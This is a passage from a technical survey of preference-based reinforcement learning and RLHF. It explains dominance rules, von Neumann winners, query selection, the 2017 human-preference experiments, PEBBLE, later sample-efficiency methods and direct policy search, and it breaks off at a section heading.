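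*Stochastic dominance* compares probabilities instead. One policy beats another if, for every trajectory τ, it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory at least as good as τ. The standard definition assumes a total order, so Fürnkranz and colleagues use a version for partial orders that Massey published in 1987. They illustrate it with four trajectories, of which one is the worst, one is the best, and the two in between are incomparable. In the glass example, C is the worst, A and B are the middle two, and the best can be a new trajectory D, in which a robot with a steadier arm arrives dry in four steps. With the numbers Fürnkranz and colleagues chose, a steady policy produces C, B, A and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and a hasty policy produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

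| Result at least as good as | Trajectories that count | Steady policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (dropped glass) | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (quick, with a spill) | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A (slow and dry) | A, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D (quick and dry) | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The steady policy dominates the hasty one because it is at least as likely to reach each level. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how many spills are as bad as one dropped glass.

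The answer depends on which sets of trajectories the rule checks. Fürnkranz and colleagues check only sets of the form "at least as good as one particular trajectory", which they call one reasonable choice. Suppose one policy produces D half the time and drops the glass the other half, while a second produces A and B equally often. The first policy has a 0.5 probability of producing D, the second has 0, and they tie in the other three rows. The first policy therefore dominates, even though it drops the glass half the time. Also checking the set "anything but a dropped glass" would prevent this, because the first policy scores 0.5 there and the second scores 1. Massey's general definition also permits such sets.

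Stochastic dominance is transitive under technical conditions on those sets, so it can rank policies consistently. But it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a policy that always produces A and one that always produces B. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, and there may be many such policies.

The third rule, *probabilistic dominance*, asks which policy wins more often. Both policies produce a trajectory, the expert picks the better one, and the policy that is more likely to win is the better policy:

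$$\Pr(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1 \sim \pi_1,\, \tau_2 \sim \pi_2}\left[\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)\right]$$

Wirth and colleagues report that Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked policies this way, treating ties and incomparable pairs as even chances. The rule can compare any two policies, and the agent can estimate the probability by counting the expert's answers.

However, as in the chemotherapy simulation, the count does not reflect how bad a defeat is. A robot that hurries and drops every tenth glass has a lower expected return under the numeric reward than one that walks carefully, but if the expert prefers B to A, it still wins 90% of their comparisons.

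### When the ranking runs in a circle

Probabilistic dominance can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose an expert ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and never makes a mistake. Each of three policies produces one of three trajectories, with equal chance:

| Policy | Possible ranks | Opponent it beats | Winning pairs out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y | 5 (9 beats 1, 6 and 8; 2 and 4 each beat 1) |
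| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z | 5 (8 beats 3, 5 and 7; 6 beats 3 and 5) |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X | 5 (5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4; 3 beats 2) |

Policy X beats policy Y, Y beats policy Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Munos and colleagues use these numbers as an example and compare them to the non-transitive dice that Gardner described in 1970. An agent that always switched to a policy that beats its current one would cycle from Y to X to Z and back to Y forever.

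Expected return cannot produce a cycle of preferences, because it gives each policy one number. If each trajectory's return equalled its rank, all three policies would have an expected return of 5. Stochastic dominance avoids the cycle because it ranks none of the three policies above another. For example, X is more likely than Y to reach at least rank 2, but Y is more likely than X to reach at least rank 5.

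Circles can also arise when several experts disagree, even if each of them is consistent. Suppose one expert ranks three trips P, Q, R from best to worst, a second ranks them Q, R, P and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Then two of the three experts prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Here the circle is among the trajectories themselves, whereas in the other example the nine trajectories have consistent scores and the circle appears only when policies are compared. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that no reward function can reproduce a circle among trajectories, because P would need a higher score than Q, Q a higher score than R, and R a higher score than P.

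It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that real comparison problems, such as choosing between ways to rank search results, regularly have no option that beats all the others. Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people have circular preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work on learning from human feedback assumes transitivity anyway, often because it simplifies the mathematics.

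### The von Neumann winner

If no single policy beats all the others, the agent can choose its policy at random. Suppose the robot picks X, Y or Z with equal chance before each trip. Against an opponent that always uses X, it has an even chance when it picks X, a 4/9 chance when it picks Y and a 5/9 chance when it picks Z:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{5}{9}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

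The result is the same against Y and Z, so no policy beats the mixture more than half the time, and neither does any other mixture of the three. Dudík and colleagues call such a mixture a *von Neumann winner*. If P(a, b) is the probability that policy a beats policy b minus the probability that it loses, a von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w(a) for which

$$\sum_a w(a)\, P(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } b$$

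To show that a von Neumann winner always exists, they treat the comparison as a game. Two players each choose a policy, possibly at random, and the player whose trajectory the expert prefers wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that there is a chance of winning that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. Since the rules treat the players alike, that chance must be one half. A strategy that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent could use the same one. If one policy beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner, and there is no need to choose at random.

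Social choice theorists, who study how groups can make decisions from individual preferences, had known the idea for decades as the *maximal lottery*. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

There are simpler ways to pick a winner from a circle. The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the most others, and the *Borda winner* is the option with the best chance of beating a random opponent. Dudík and colleagues object that both can change when someone adds a copy of an existing option. Among X, Y and Z, both methods give a three-way tie. If Y is listed twice, X wins by both methods because it now beats two opponents instead of one. This is a serious flaw when an agent searches a large set of policies, many of which may behave identically. The von Neumann winner splits Y's third of the probability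 between the two copies. Even so, in 94.2% of the sets of comparisons that *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) examined, every Copeland winner was also part of the von Neumann mixture.

A von Neumann winner may still be the wrong policy to use. On one trip in nine, the equal mixture of X, Y and Z produces the worst of the nine trajectories, such as a dropped glass, which X or Z alone would never produce. The mixture guarantees an even chance of winning each comparison, but that guarantee, like probabilistic dominance, does not depend on how bad the losses are.

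The conflict with expected return disappears if the expert's answers come from a hidden reward and the environment involves no chance. In that case, Wang and colleagues explain, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest return. If the robot could produce trajectory 9 every time, it would do so and never lose to another trajectory. It needs a mixture only because, through chance, a policy that sometimes produces 9 also produces 2 and 4.

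### Who uses it

Dudík and colleagues developed the von Neumann winner for systems that repeatedly show people two options, such as two rankings of search results, and learn from which one they prefer. Wang and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning with trajectory preferences. In their setup, one player acts in each of two copies of the environment, and the expert's preference between their trajectories is the payoff. Swamy and colleagues showed that one agent playing against itself is enough, and tested this on simulated control tasks. When the combined preferences of several groups formed a cycle, their method consistently found the mixture, while a method based on a learned reward always settled on a single behaviour.

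Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models that summarise text. They motivate it with an example of three groups and three possible responses. Each group prefers one response to another and is indifferent between the other pairs, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the von Neumann winner is a mixture that gives the three responses with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A learned reward scores one response slightly higher, so a policy that maximises the reward always gives that response. A small change in group sizes can make this policy switch completely to another response, but it changes the mixture only slightly. Munos and colleagues consider the mixture a better reflection of a diverse population. Their argument is strongest when the responses differ in taste and weaker when one of them could do harm.

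*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies the same solution to evaluating AI agents by comparison, where the combined preferences of many users may not yield a single best agent. For language models, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states the guarantee as a win rate of one half against any other model that gives a single response.

Methods built on this theory do not always handle circles in practice. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In experiments from 2024, three rounds of training raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, after adjusting for response length. GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the final comparison, and each result comes from a single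 run. The theory guarantees that the average of all the policies from training approaches the von Neumann winner, but the practical version keeps only one policy. In this version, the rater also scores each response, and the preferences are built from those scores. Because scores put the responses to a prompt in a total order, the preferences cannot form a circle, so the gain does not show that the method can handle one.

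## The training loop with an expert in it

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an expert does the work that the reward function does in the standard loop. The expert may be a specialist, a lay person, a program or another AI model. Training repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces some trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks two of them, or a short segment of each, and asks the expert to compare them. One such request is a *query*.
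3. The expert says which of the two is better.
4. The algorithm adds the answer to the stored comparisons.
5. From the stored comparisons it computes a new policy, either directly or by first fitting a numeric function, the *learned reward*, that agrees with the answers.
6. The agent acts under the new policy and produces behaviour that the expert has not seen yet, and the cycle starts again.

At the start, the robot with the full glass moves at random. On one trip it drops the glass immediately, and on another it gets three tiles closer to the table before the glass falls. The expert prefers the longer trip. After enough answers like this, the robot reaches the table, and the expert starts comparing trips with finer differences, such as the careful trajectory A and the hurried trajectory B. An expert who wants to avoid spills picks A. If the robot later finds a shortcut that passes too close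 to a person, the expert can pick a trip that keeps its distance, even if nobody had thought about people when training began.

### How the two loops compare

| | Standard loop | Loop with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | A reward function that a designer wrote | An expert who compares behaviour |
| When it arrives | After every action | When the expert answers a query, often long after the agent acted |
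| What it covers | One action in one state | Two whole trajectories or segments |
| Cost | Design work before training, then almost nothing | Seconds or minutes of the expert's time for every answer |
| Who can change the goal during training | Nobody, unless the designer stops and rewrites the reward | The expert, by answering differently |

The standard loop gives the robot ten numbers for trajectory A, one per step. Comparing A with B gives it a single answer for the 14 steps of the two trajectories combined, without showing which steps made one better. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) counts this as one bit of feedback per episode. It describes preferences as often more reliable than numeric ratings, though they carry less information.

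An expert who can change the goal can also change it by accident. Suppose the expert favours quick trips in the first week and dry floors in the second. The stored comparisons then contradict each other, and the learned reward that best fits them all is a compromise the expert never wanted. This possible drift is one reason Wirth and colleagues call the learned function a "utility" and keep "reward" for a function that stays fixed.

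### Two budgets and two unknowns

Training with an expert uses two limited resources, steps in the environment and queries to the expert. In a simulator, steps take only computing time, while every query takes up someone's attention. On a physical robot, steps also take real time and can break objects. Wirth and colleagues point out that many algorithms ignore the difference between what steps and queries require, and that some ask the expert to judge every trajectory. Asking about every trajectory is wasteful because the agent can still learn how the environment behaves from trajectories the expert never sees.

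The agent has to learn both how the world responds to its actions and what the expert wants. The robot can learn from a thousand unobserved trips that a quick step spills water from a full glass, but not whether the expert minds a wet floor. The expert may settle that with one answer, but the answer won't help the robot predict which steps will spill.

Most interactive algorithms in the survey explore only the environment. They add randomness to the agent's actions and rely on the resulting variety to reveal the expert's preferences as well. This fails if the trajectories never differ in something that matters to the expert. For example, if every early trip stays far from a laptop on a side table, no query about those trips can reveal that the expert wants water kept away from electronics.

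Akrour and colleagues, in several papers between 2011 and 2014, used separate methods for the two unknowns. They searched for a good policy under the current estimate of what the expert wanted, and added a term to that estimate to favour behaviour that would reveal more about the expert. In their first version, this term rewarded policies for visiting different states from earlier policies. This approach needs many more trajectories, because the search updates the policy several times before each query.

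The expert can also do part of the exploration. Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015) built a system for robot arms that did tasks such as moving a glass of water without spilling it or moving one near a laptop. The robot showed five trajectories, and the user picked the best or supplied a better one. Picking the best of five implies four comparisons, and a correction can show the robot behaviour it might never have found. After 20 rounds in which users only picked the best trajectory, the system scored between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the group of tasks, where 1 means that its top choice was as good as the best available trajectory. The scores were based on an expert's ratings of 2,100 trajectories.

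### Choosing the query

A set of 100 trajectories contains 4,950 possible pairs. At five seconds per answer, an expert would need almost seven hours to compare them all. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show the expert.

One rule is to compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. This takes only 99 queries for 100 trajectories, or about eight minutes. A method that Wirth and others published in 2016 narrows this further by querying only one of the current policy's trajectories, the one with the highest expected score under the learned reward. This rule concentrates the queries on good behaviour, but like most trajectory comparisons, it requires the trajectories to start from the same state.

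Another rule is to choose pairs on which fitted models disagree. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted three reward functions, each to a different random sample of the answers. Their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three functions' predictions differed most. Suppose the three functions give A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating B, and a 99%, 98% and 97% chance of beating C, the trip with the dropped glass. The program would show the expert A and B. A pair can also be a close call without any disagreement. If all three functions give A a 50% chance against some other careful trip, they agree, and the expert's answer would probably be a coin toss.

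Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the answer matters. The functions may disagree about which of two dropped glasses is worse, though a good policy will drop neither. Akrour and colleagues addressed this in 2012 with a rule based on expected gain. If τ* is the best trajectory so far and U is a trajectory's score under the learned reward, the value of showing a new trajectory τ is

$$\Pr(\tau \succ \tau^*)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(\tau) \mid \tau \succ \tau^*\right] + \Pr(\tau^* \succ \tau)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(\tau^*) \mid \tau^* \succ \tau\right]$$

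This is the expected score of whichever trajectory wins, given what the answer reveals about the expert. Suppose, for example, that A is the best trip so far and two learned rewards fit the earlier answers equally well. In one, the expert cares mostly about speed, and in the other, mostly about a dry floor.

| New trajectory to compare with A | Score if speed matters | Score if a dry floor matters | Average score | Value of showing it |
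|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trip, one step shorter than A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B (quick, with a spill) | 10 | 2 | 6 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 |
| C (dropped glass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A scores 6 under both rewards. The 2016 rule would select the shorter careful trip, which has the highest average score, although the answer to that query is already certain. B has the highest expected gain, because the robot benefits a lot if the expert turns out to care about speed and can go back to A if not. If B scored only 7.5 under the speed reward, the value of showing it would fall to 6.75 and the shorter careful trip would be chosen instead, even though the two rewards would still differ on whether B is better than A.

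There is little evidence on which rule for choosing questions works best. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues compared asking about policies that behave very differently with asking the question expected to change the algorithm's beliefs the most. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no comparison that covered all the rules. Christiano and colleagues tested their rule against choosing questions at random and found that their rule gave worse results on some tasks.

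### Asking once or asking throughout

An algorithm can also collect all its comparisons before training, which suits fields where the comparisons already exist. In chess work published in 2012 and 2015, Wirth and Fürnkranz's algorithm derived preferences from the annotations in game databases and learned to evaluate positions. Its best version approached the strength of a nearly optimal handwritten evaluation, but it needed 2.12 million preferences, although the evaluation used only 15 features, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

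One-off collection is weak because the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated this with Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the game. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same long volley endlessly. The glass robot could fail in the same way. Comparisons between random trips mostly reflect how soon the glass falls. A reward fitted to them favours holding on to the glass, which a robot can do forever by never moving. With repeated querying, the expert would soon see the motionless robot next to one moving towards the table, and could correct the mistake.

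The program can ask for comparisons less often as training proceeds. In the robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained agent, then gradually reduced the rate of questions to half its initial level after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. For the Atari video games, the program fitted the learned reward only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that comparisons of recent behaviour had enough influence.

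The timing of queries also determines how many expert answers and training steps the algorithm uses. Optimising the policy fully between queries takes few answers but many steps. Early in training, many of those steps are wasted because the algorithm is optimising the policy for a poor estimate of what the expert wants. Querying the expert after each policy update corrects the estimate sooner but takes more of the expert's time.

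### The experiments of 2017

Before 2017, researchers had used preferences mainly on small problems. Akrour and colleagues, for example, used handwritten features to describe behaviour in small discrete tasks and in continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games, in which the learned reward had to work from screen images.

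Their system ran three processes in parallel:

- The agent acted and improved its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the learned reward in place of a true one.
- A program selected pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sent them to a person.
- A third process kept refitting the learned reward to the answers.

None of the processes waited for the others, so the agent could take thousands of steps while a person was still looking at two clips.

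The clips lasted between one and two seconds. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. Single frames were much less informative, and on the robotics tasks the system would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with them.

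People could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. These options resemble strict preference, indifference and incomparability. The system counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, but it had no way to represent incomparability and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare.

Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The robotics tasks used 700 human answers each and the Atari games 5,500, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On an Atari game, the clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The conference abstract of Christiano and colleagues gives an overall share of about 0.1%.

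To measure success, the researchers chose tasks that already had a numeric reward and hid it from the agent. They also removed indirect clues by blacking out the score on the Atari screens and no longer ending an episode when a robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from the ending that falling was bad. They then compared agents trained on human answers, agents trained on answers from a simulated expert that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and agents trained directly on the true reward.

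On the eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better overall than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the simulated expert's answers contain only information already in the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, so it guided the agent better along the way.

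Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

The seven Atari games were harder. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, agents trained on simulated answers eventually came close but learned more slowly. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they improved a lot but never matched the agents trained on the true reward. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past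 the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

In the racing game *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on human preferences beat the one trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent that drives at random almost never manages, so the true reward gave the agent little to learn from. People, however, preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. A different algorithm, DQN, learned from the game's own reward and did about as well as the human-trained agent, so the advantage depended partly on which algorithm learned from the score.

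The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because each comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. Most of the people were also contractors who followed written instructions on what counted as good behaviour. For the one-legged Hopper robot, for example, the researchers asked them to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and then, in a near tie, at how high it was. The researchers therefore still specified the task, but in words instead of numbers. The experiments show that people can convey such a specification through a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, but they provide less evidence about goals that nobody can write down.

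Three demonstrations come closer to that case. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and the *Enduro* agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves and judged the results by eye because no true reward existed.

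The system was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers cost about $36, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They argued that at those prices, further savings in human time would soon matter little. That holds for tasks an untrained person can judge in a few seconds, but not if each answer requires an oncologist to study two treatments.

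### PEBBLE and the use of unlabelled experience

*PEBBLE* (2021) made two changes to help the agent learn more from each of the expert's answers. The first addresses the start of training, when the agent acts randomly. Two clips of a robot twitching on the floor are hard to rank, and the answer is of little use. A PEBBLE agent therefore first explores without receiving answers, trying to reach as many different states as possible, so that the expert sees varied behaviour when the queries start.

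The other change is that PEBBLE reuses old experience. The policy algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used learn from recent steps and then discard them, whereas PEBBLE stores the steps and recalculates their rewards whenever the learned reward changes. Suppose the glass robot made 500 hurried trips before the expert first showed a dislike of spills. Once the learned reward reflects that dislike, the robot can learn what to avoid from all 500 trips without repeating any of them.

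On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a simulated expert to match an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50 answers of their own, compared with 900 in a 2017 demonstration. The two backflip demonstrations were separate, so the difference doesn't measure how many answers PEBBLE saves.

Performance still falls quickly when answers are scarce. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBBLE on a simulated two-legged walker. PEBBLE averaged 74% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward when it had 500 simulated answers, but only 21% when it had 50. The paper's own method raised the figure for 50 answers to 66%. It trains part of the reward network to predict what happens after each action,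 using every step the agent takes, whether or not the expert has given an answer about it. The network therefore already links a quick step to the spill that follows, and needs fewer comparisons to learn that the expert dislikes both. The gains were smaller on tasks where a robot arm handled objects. For pressing a button, with 2,500 answers, the better of two versions raised the figure from 37% to 49%, and the other failed completely.

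### Reducing queries in 2026

Work from 2026 addresses the shortage of answers in several ways. One is to aim queries at what the expert has not yet made clear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from teaching that the person has already given. Because attention is limited, someone who shows a robot how to carry a glass may concentrate on keeping it level and give no clear guidance about the laptop. Earlier methods could detect such a gap but asked the person to teach the task again. The new method directs comparisons at the neglected feature and adds to each query an explanation of what to look at. In simulation, the targeted queries beat a standard method for choosing queries by up to 30.8% when there were few queries.

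Better estimates of uncertainty can help too. Keeping several complete neural networks and checking where their predictions differ is a crude way to measure uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead trains one network on a few initial answers, records how its parameters move during training, and tracks uncertainty along only the main directions of movement. This gives a much smaller description of the uncertainty, which the method updates after each answer and uses to choose the next query until the query budget runs out.

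Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, explore both unknowns with a single score. Their agent learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate possible trajectories over the next H steps, and selects actions that maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H \left(\hat q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right)$$

Here r̂ is the learned reward and q̂ is the estimated value of everything after step H. The σ terms measure how uncertain the agent is about the reward, the dynamics of the environment and the long-run value, and the λ weights determine how much it seeks out that uncertainty. A trajectory can score well because its estimated return is high or because the agent would learn something from it. The method chooses queries similarly, preferring pairs that look promising and whose reward is uncertain. Once the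 query budget is used up, the agent stops this exploration and follows its learned policy.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method's success rate averaged 76.1% over training. A version without the uncertainty terms and the query selection averaged 62.6%, and two older methods averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. Removing only the query selection lowered the average to 69.3%, so the choice of questions accounted for about half of the improvement over the plain version. On the door-opening task, the full method averaged 70.7%, while a common alternative, asking about the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, succeeded 0.1% of the time. In the main comparison, Nabail and colleagues used the query budgets from earlier papers, so the improvement mainly shows that the agent needs fewer steps in the environment rather than fewer answers.

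Other researchers work with a fixed set of recorded trajectories, for instance because letting an untrained agent act would be too dangerous. *OPRIDE* (2026) attributes the large number of answers needed in this setting to uninformative queries and to policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. It selects the most informative pairs from the recordings and adjusts the discount factor during training to limit this exploitation. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) first learns a general description of behaviour from the recordings alone, so the expert's comparisons only have to establish which kinds of behaviour are good. Both papers report that their methods need substantially fewer answers.

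The most ambitious approach, *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses no human answers about the new task and instead reuses a modest number of comparisons from related tasks. In earlier work on transferring preferences, Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on about ten tasks with thousands of answers each, and still needed hundreds or thousands more for a new task. *PrefO2O* learns a common description of how two trajectories differ, matches pairs from the new task to similar pairs from the old ones, and copies the old answers, giving less weight to those from poor matches. The paper reports that it matches or outperforms methods trained with human answers on simulated robot tasks.

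Copying answers from one task to another only works if people want similar things in both. People who compare robots carrying boxes probably prefer quick trips, and a robot that applies those answers to carrying a full glass will learn to hurry and spill. Nobody would notice the mistake from the answers, because none of them are about the glass.

### An older and a newer name

The older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, describes the kind of feedback the agent gets, while the newer one, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), describes who gives it. Both names fit the most common case, in which a person compares pieces of behaviour, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* treats them as the same thing. Taken literally, only RLHF covers a person who rates each trip from 1 to 10 without stating a preference between trips, and only the older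 name covers the experiments of Nabail and colleagues, in which a simulated expert supplies the preferences. Papers on robotics still often use the older name, while RLHF is the usual term for language models.

### The loop for language models

For a language model, the starting state is the *prompt*, such as a user's question. Each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word, and the state is the text so far. The complete answer is the trajectory. In its basic form, the loop looks like this:

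1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, or another AI model, picks the better answer.
3. The algorithm stores the choice, along with choices about many other prompts.
4. It trains the model to write answers more like the preferred ones, often with the help of a learned reward that scores whole answers.
5. The model answers new prompts, and developers may collect another round of comparisons.

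This setting avoids two difficulties of the robot's loop. Both answers begin from the same prompt, so neither has an easier start. The model also doesn't need to explore an environment while it writes, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. Only the expert's preferences remain unknown. If the model also uses tools, such as a web search, the results of its actions become uncertain again.

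The model can also already write when the comparisons begin, because it has been trained on a huge amount of text and usually on examples of good answers. Its first pairs are therefore worth comparing, whereas PEBBLE needs a separate exploration phase to produce useful first pairs.

An expert reading at 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, at least 30 times as long as the three to five seconds a contractor took to compare a pair of clips in 2017. The expert's choice also covers hundreds of tokens at once, so if one answer wins because of a single correct sentence, the comparison doesn't identify that sentence.

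Developers often collect comparisons in large batches, with long stretches of training between them. This makes the work easier to organise, but it brings back the problem from Pong. As the model changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the learned reward becomes less reliable. To limit this, developers commonly penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version. They can also collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the cycle, as Tsai and colleagues did for three rounds with GPT-4o as the expert.

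## Three ways to get from comparisons to a policy

At the fifth step of the loop, the algorithm turns the stored comparisons into a new policy. Wirth and colleagues group the methods by what they learn from the comparisons:

- *Direct policy search* looks for a policy that fits the expert's answers.
- A *preference model* predicts which of two actions is better in a given state, and the policy takes the predicted favourite.
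- A *learned reward* gives behaviour a numeric score, and standard reinforcement learning maximises it.

The choice affects how many answers the method needs, whether it can reuse old ones, and what it has to assume about the expert.

### Searching for a policy directly

Direct search starts with a policy that has a fixed form and a list of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, that determine its behaviour. For the glass robot, these might be its speed with a full glass, its speed with a partly empty one, and the distance it keeps from people.

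Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done. Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between clip τ and the clips that a policy with parameters θ would produce from the same state. The distance adds up the differences in states and actions, step by step. If θ describes the target policy, the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

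$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta) - d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when both clips are equally close to the target. A larger σ means that the expert makes more mistakes. The algorithm works like this:

1. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible parameters.
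2. It draws two policies from the distribution and runs both from the same state for a short time.
3. If the two clips differ enough to be worth a question, it asks the expert to compare them.
4. It raises the probability of parameters that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally returns the most probable policy it has found.

Suppose there are only two candidate policies, one careful and one hurried, each with a probability of 50%, and their clips are 2σ apart. An expert who wants the careful policy picks the careful clip with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, while an expert who wants the hurried policy picks it with probability 2.3%. One answer in favour of the careful clip therefore raises the probability of the careful policy from 50% to 97.7%.

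Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard control problems, with policies of 12 to 100 parameters, and it learned a good policy in all of them. In one problem, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, 50 well-chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Many policies for this problem behave almost identically, so random queries often showed two clips that were hard to tell apart. In another problem, 25 random queries were enough to learn to swing a two-part robot into a handstand.

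These results are probably better than the method would achieve with a human expert. The expert was a program that compared clips by their distance from a target policy, exactly as the algorithm assumed, and a person may judge differently. For example, tilting the glass two degrees further barely changes the distance between two trips, but it can cause a spill. Wirth and colleagues note that a meaningful distance is hard to define for many tasks.

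Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in a paper also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do without a distance. They use an *evolution strategy*, which generates a batch of candidate policies, keeps the best few, and generates the next batch from those. This kind of search needs to know which candidates are best but not by how much, so comparisons are enough. To find the best candidates, the algorithm holds a race. Each candidate produces trajectories, the expert compares them with those of other candidates, and the algorithm records how often each candidate wins. After n trajectories from each, the true winning probability for a pair is very likely to be within

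$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

of the observed share. K is the number of candidates, n_max is the largest number of trajectories a candidate may produce, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong selection. The algorithm can decide a pair once this range no longer includes one half.

One of the paper's experiments used ten candidates, a limit of 300 trajectories and a risk of 5%. With these settings, a candidate that wins 70% of its comparisons with another needs about 175 trajectories before the race can conclude that it is better. If the expert compares trajectories one to one, that pair takes about 175 queries, and ten candidates form 45 pairs. The race can end before every pair is decided, but a batch of similar policies could still take thousands of queries, and the count starts again with each new batch. For this reason, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022),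 in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the race less efficient with feedback than the method of Wilson and colleagues.

The race can handle cyclic preferences because it ranks candidates by how many others they beat. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, and all three beat every other candidate. If the race selects three candidates and has enough trajectories to determine the winner of each pair, it keeps X, Y and Z with high probability.

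### Predicting the better action

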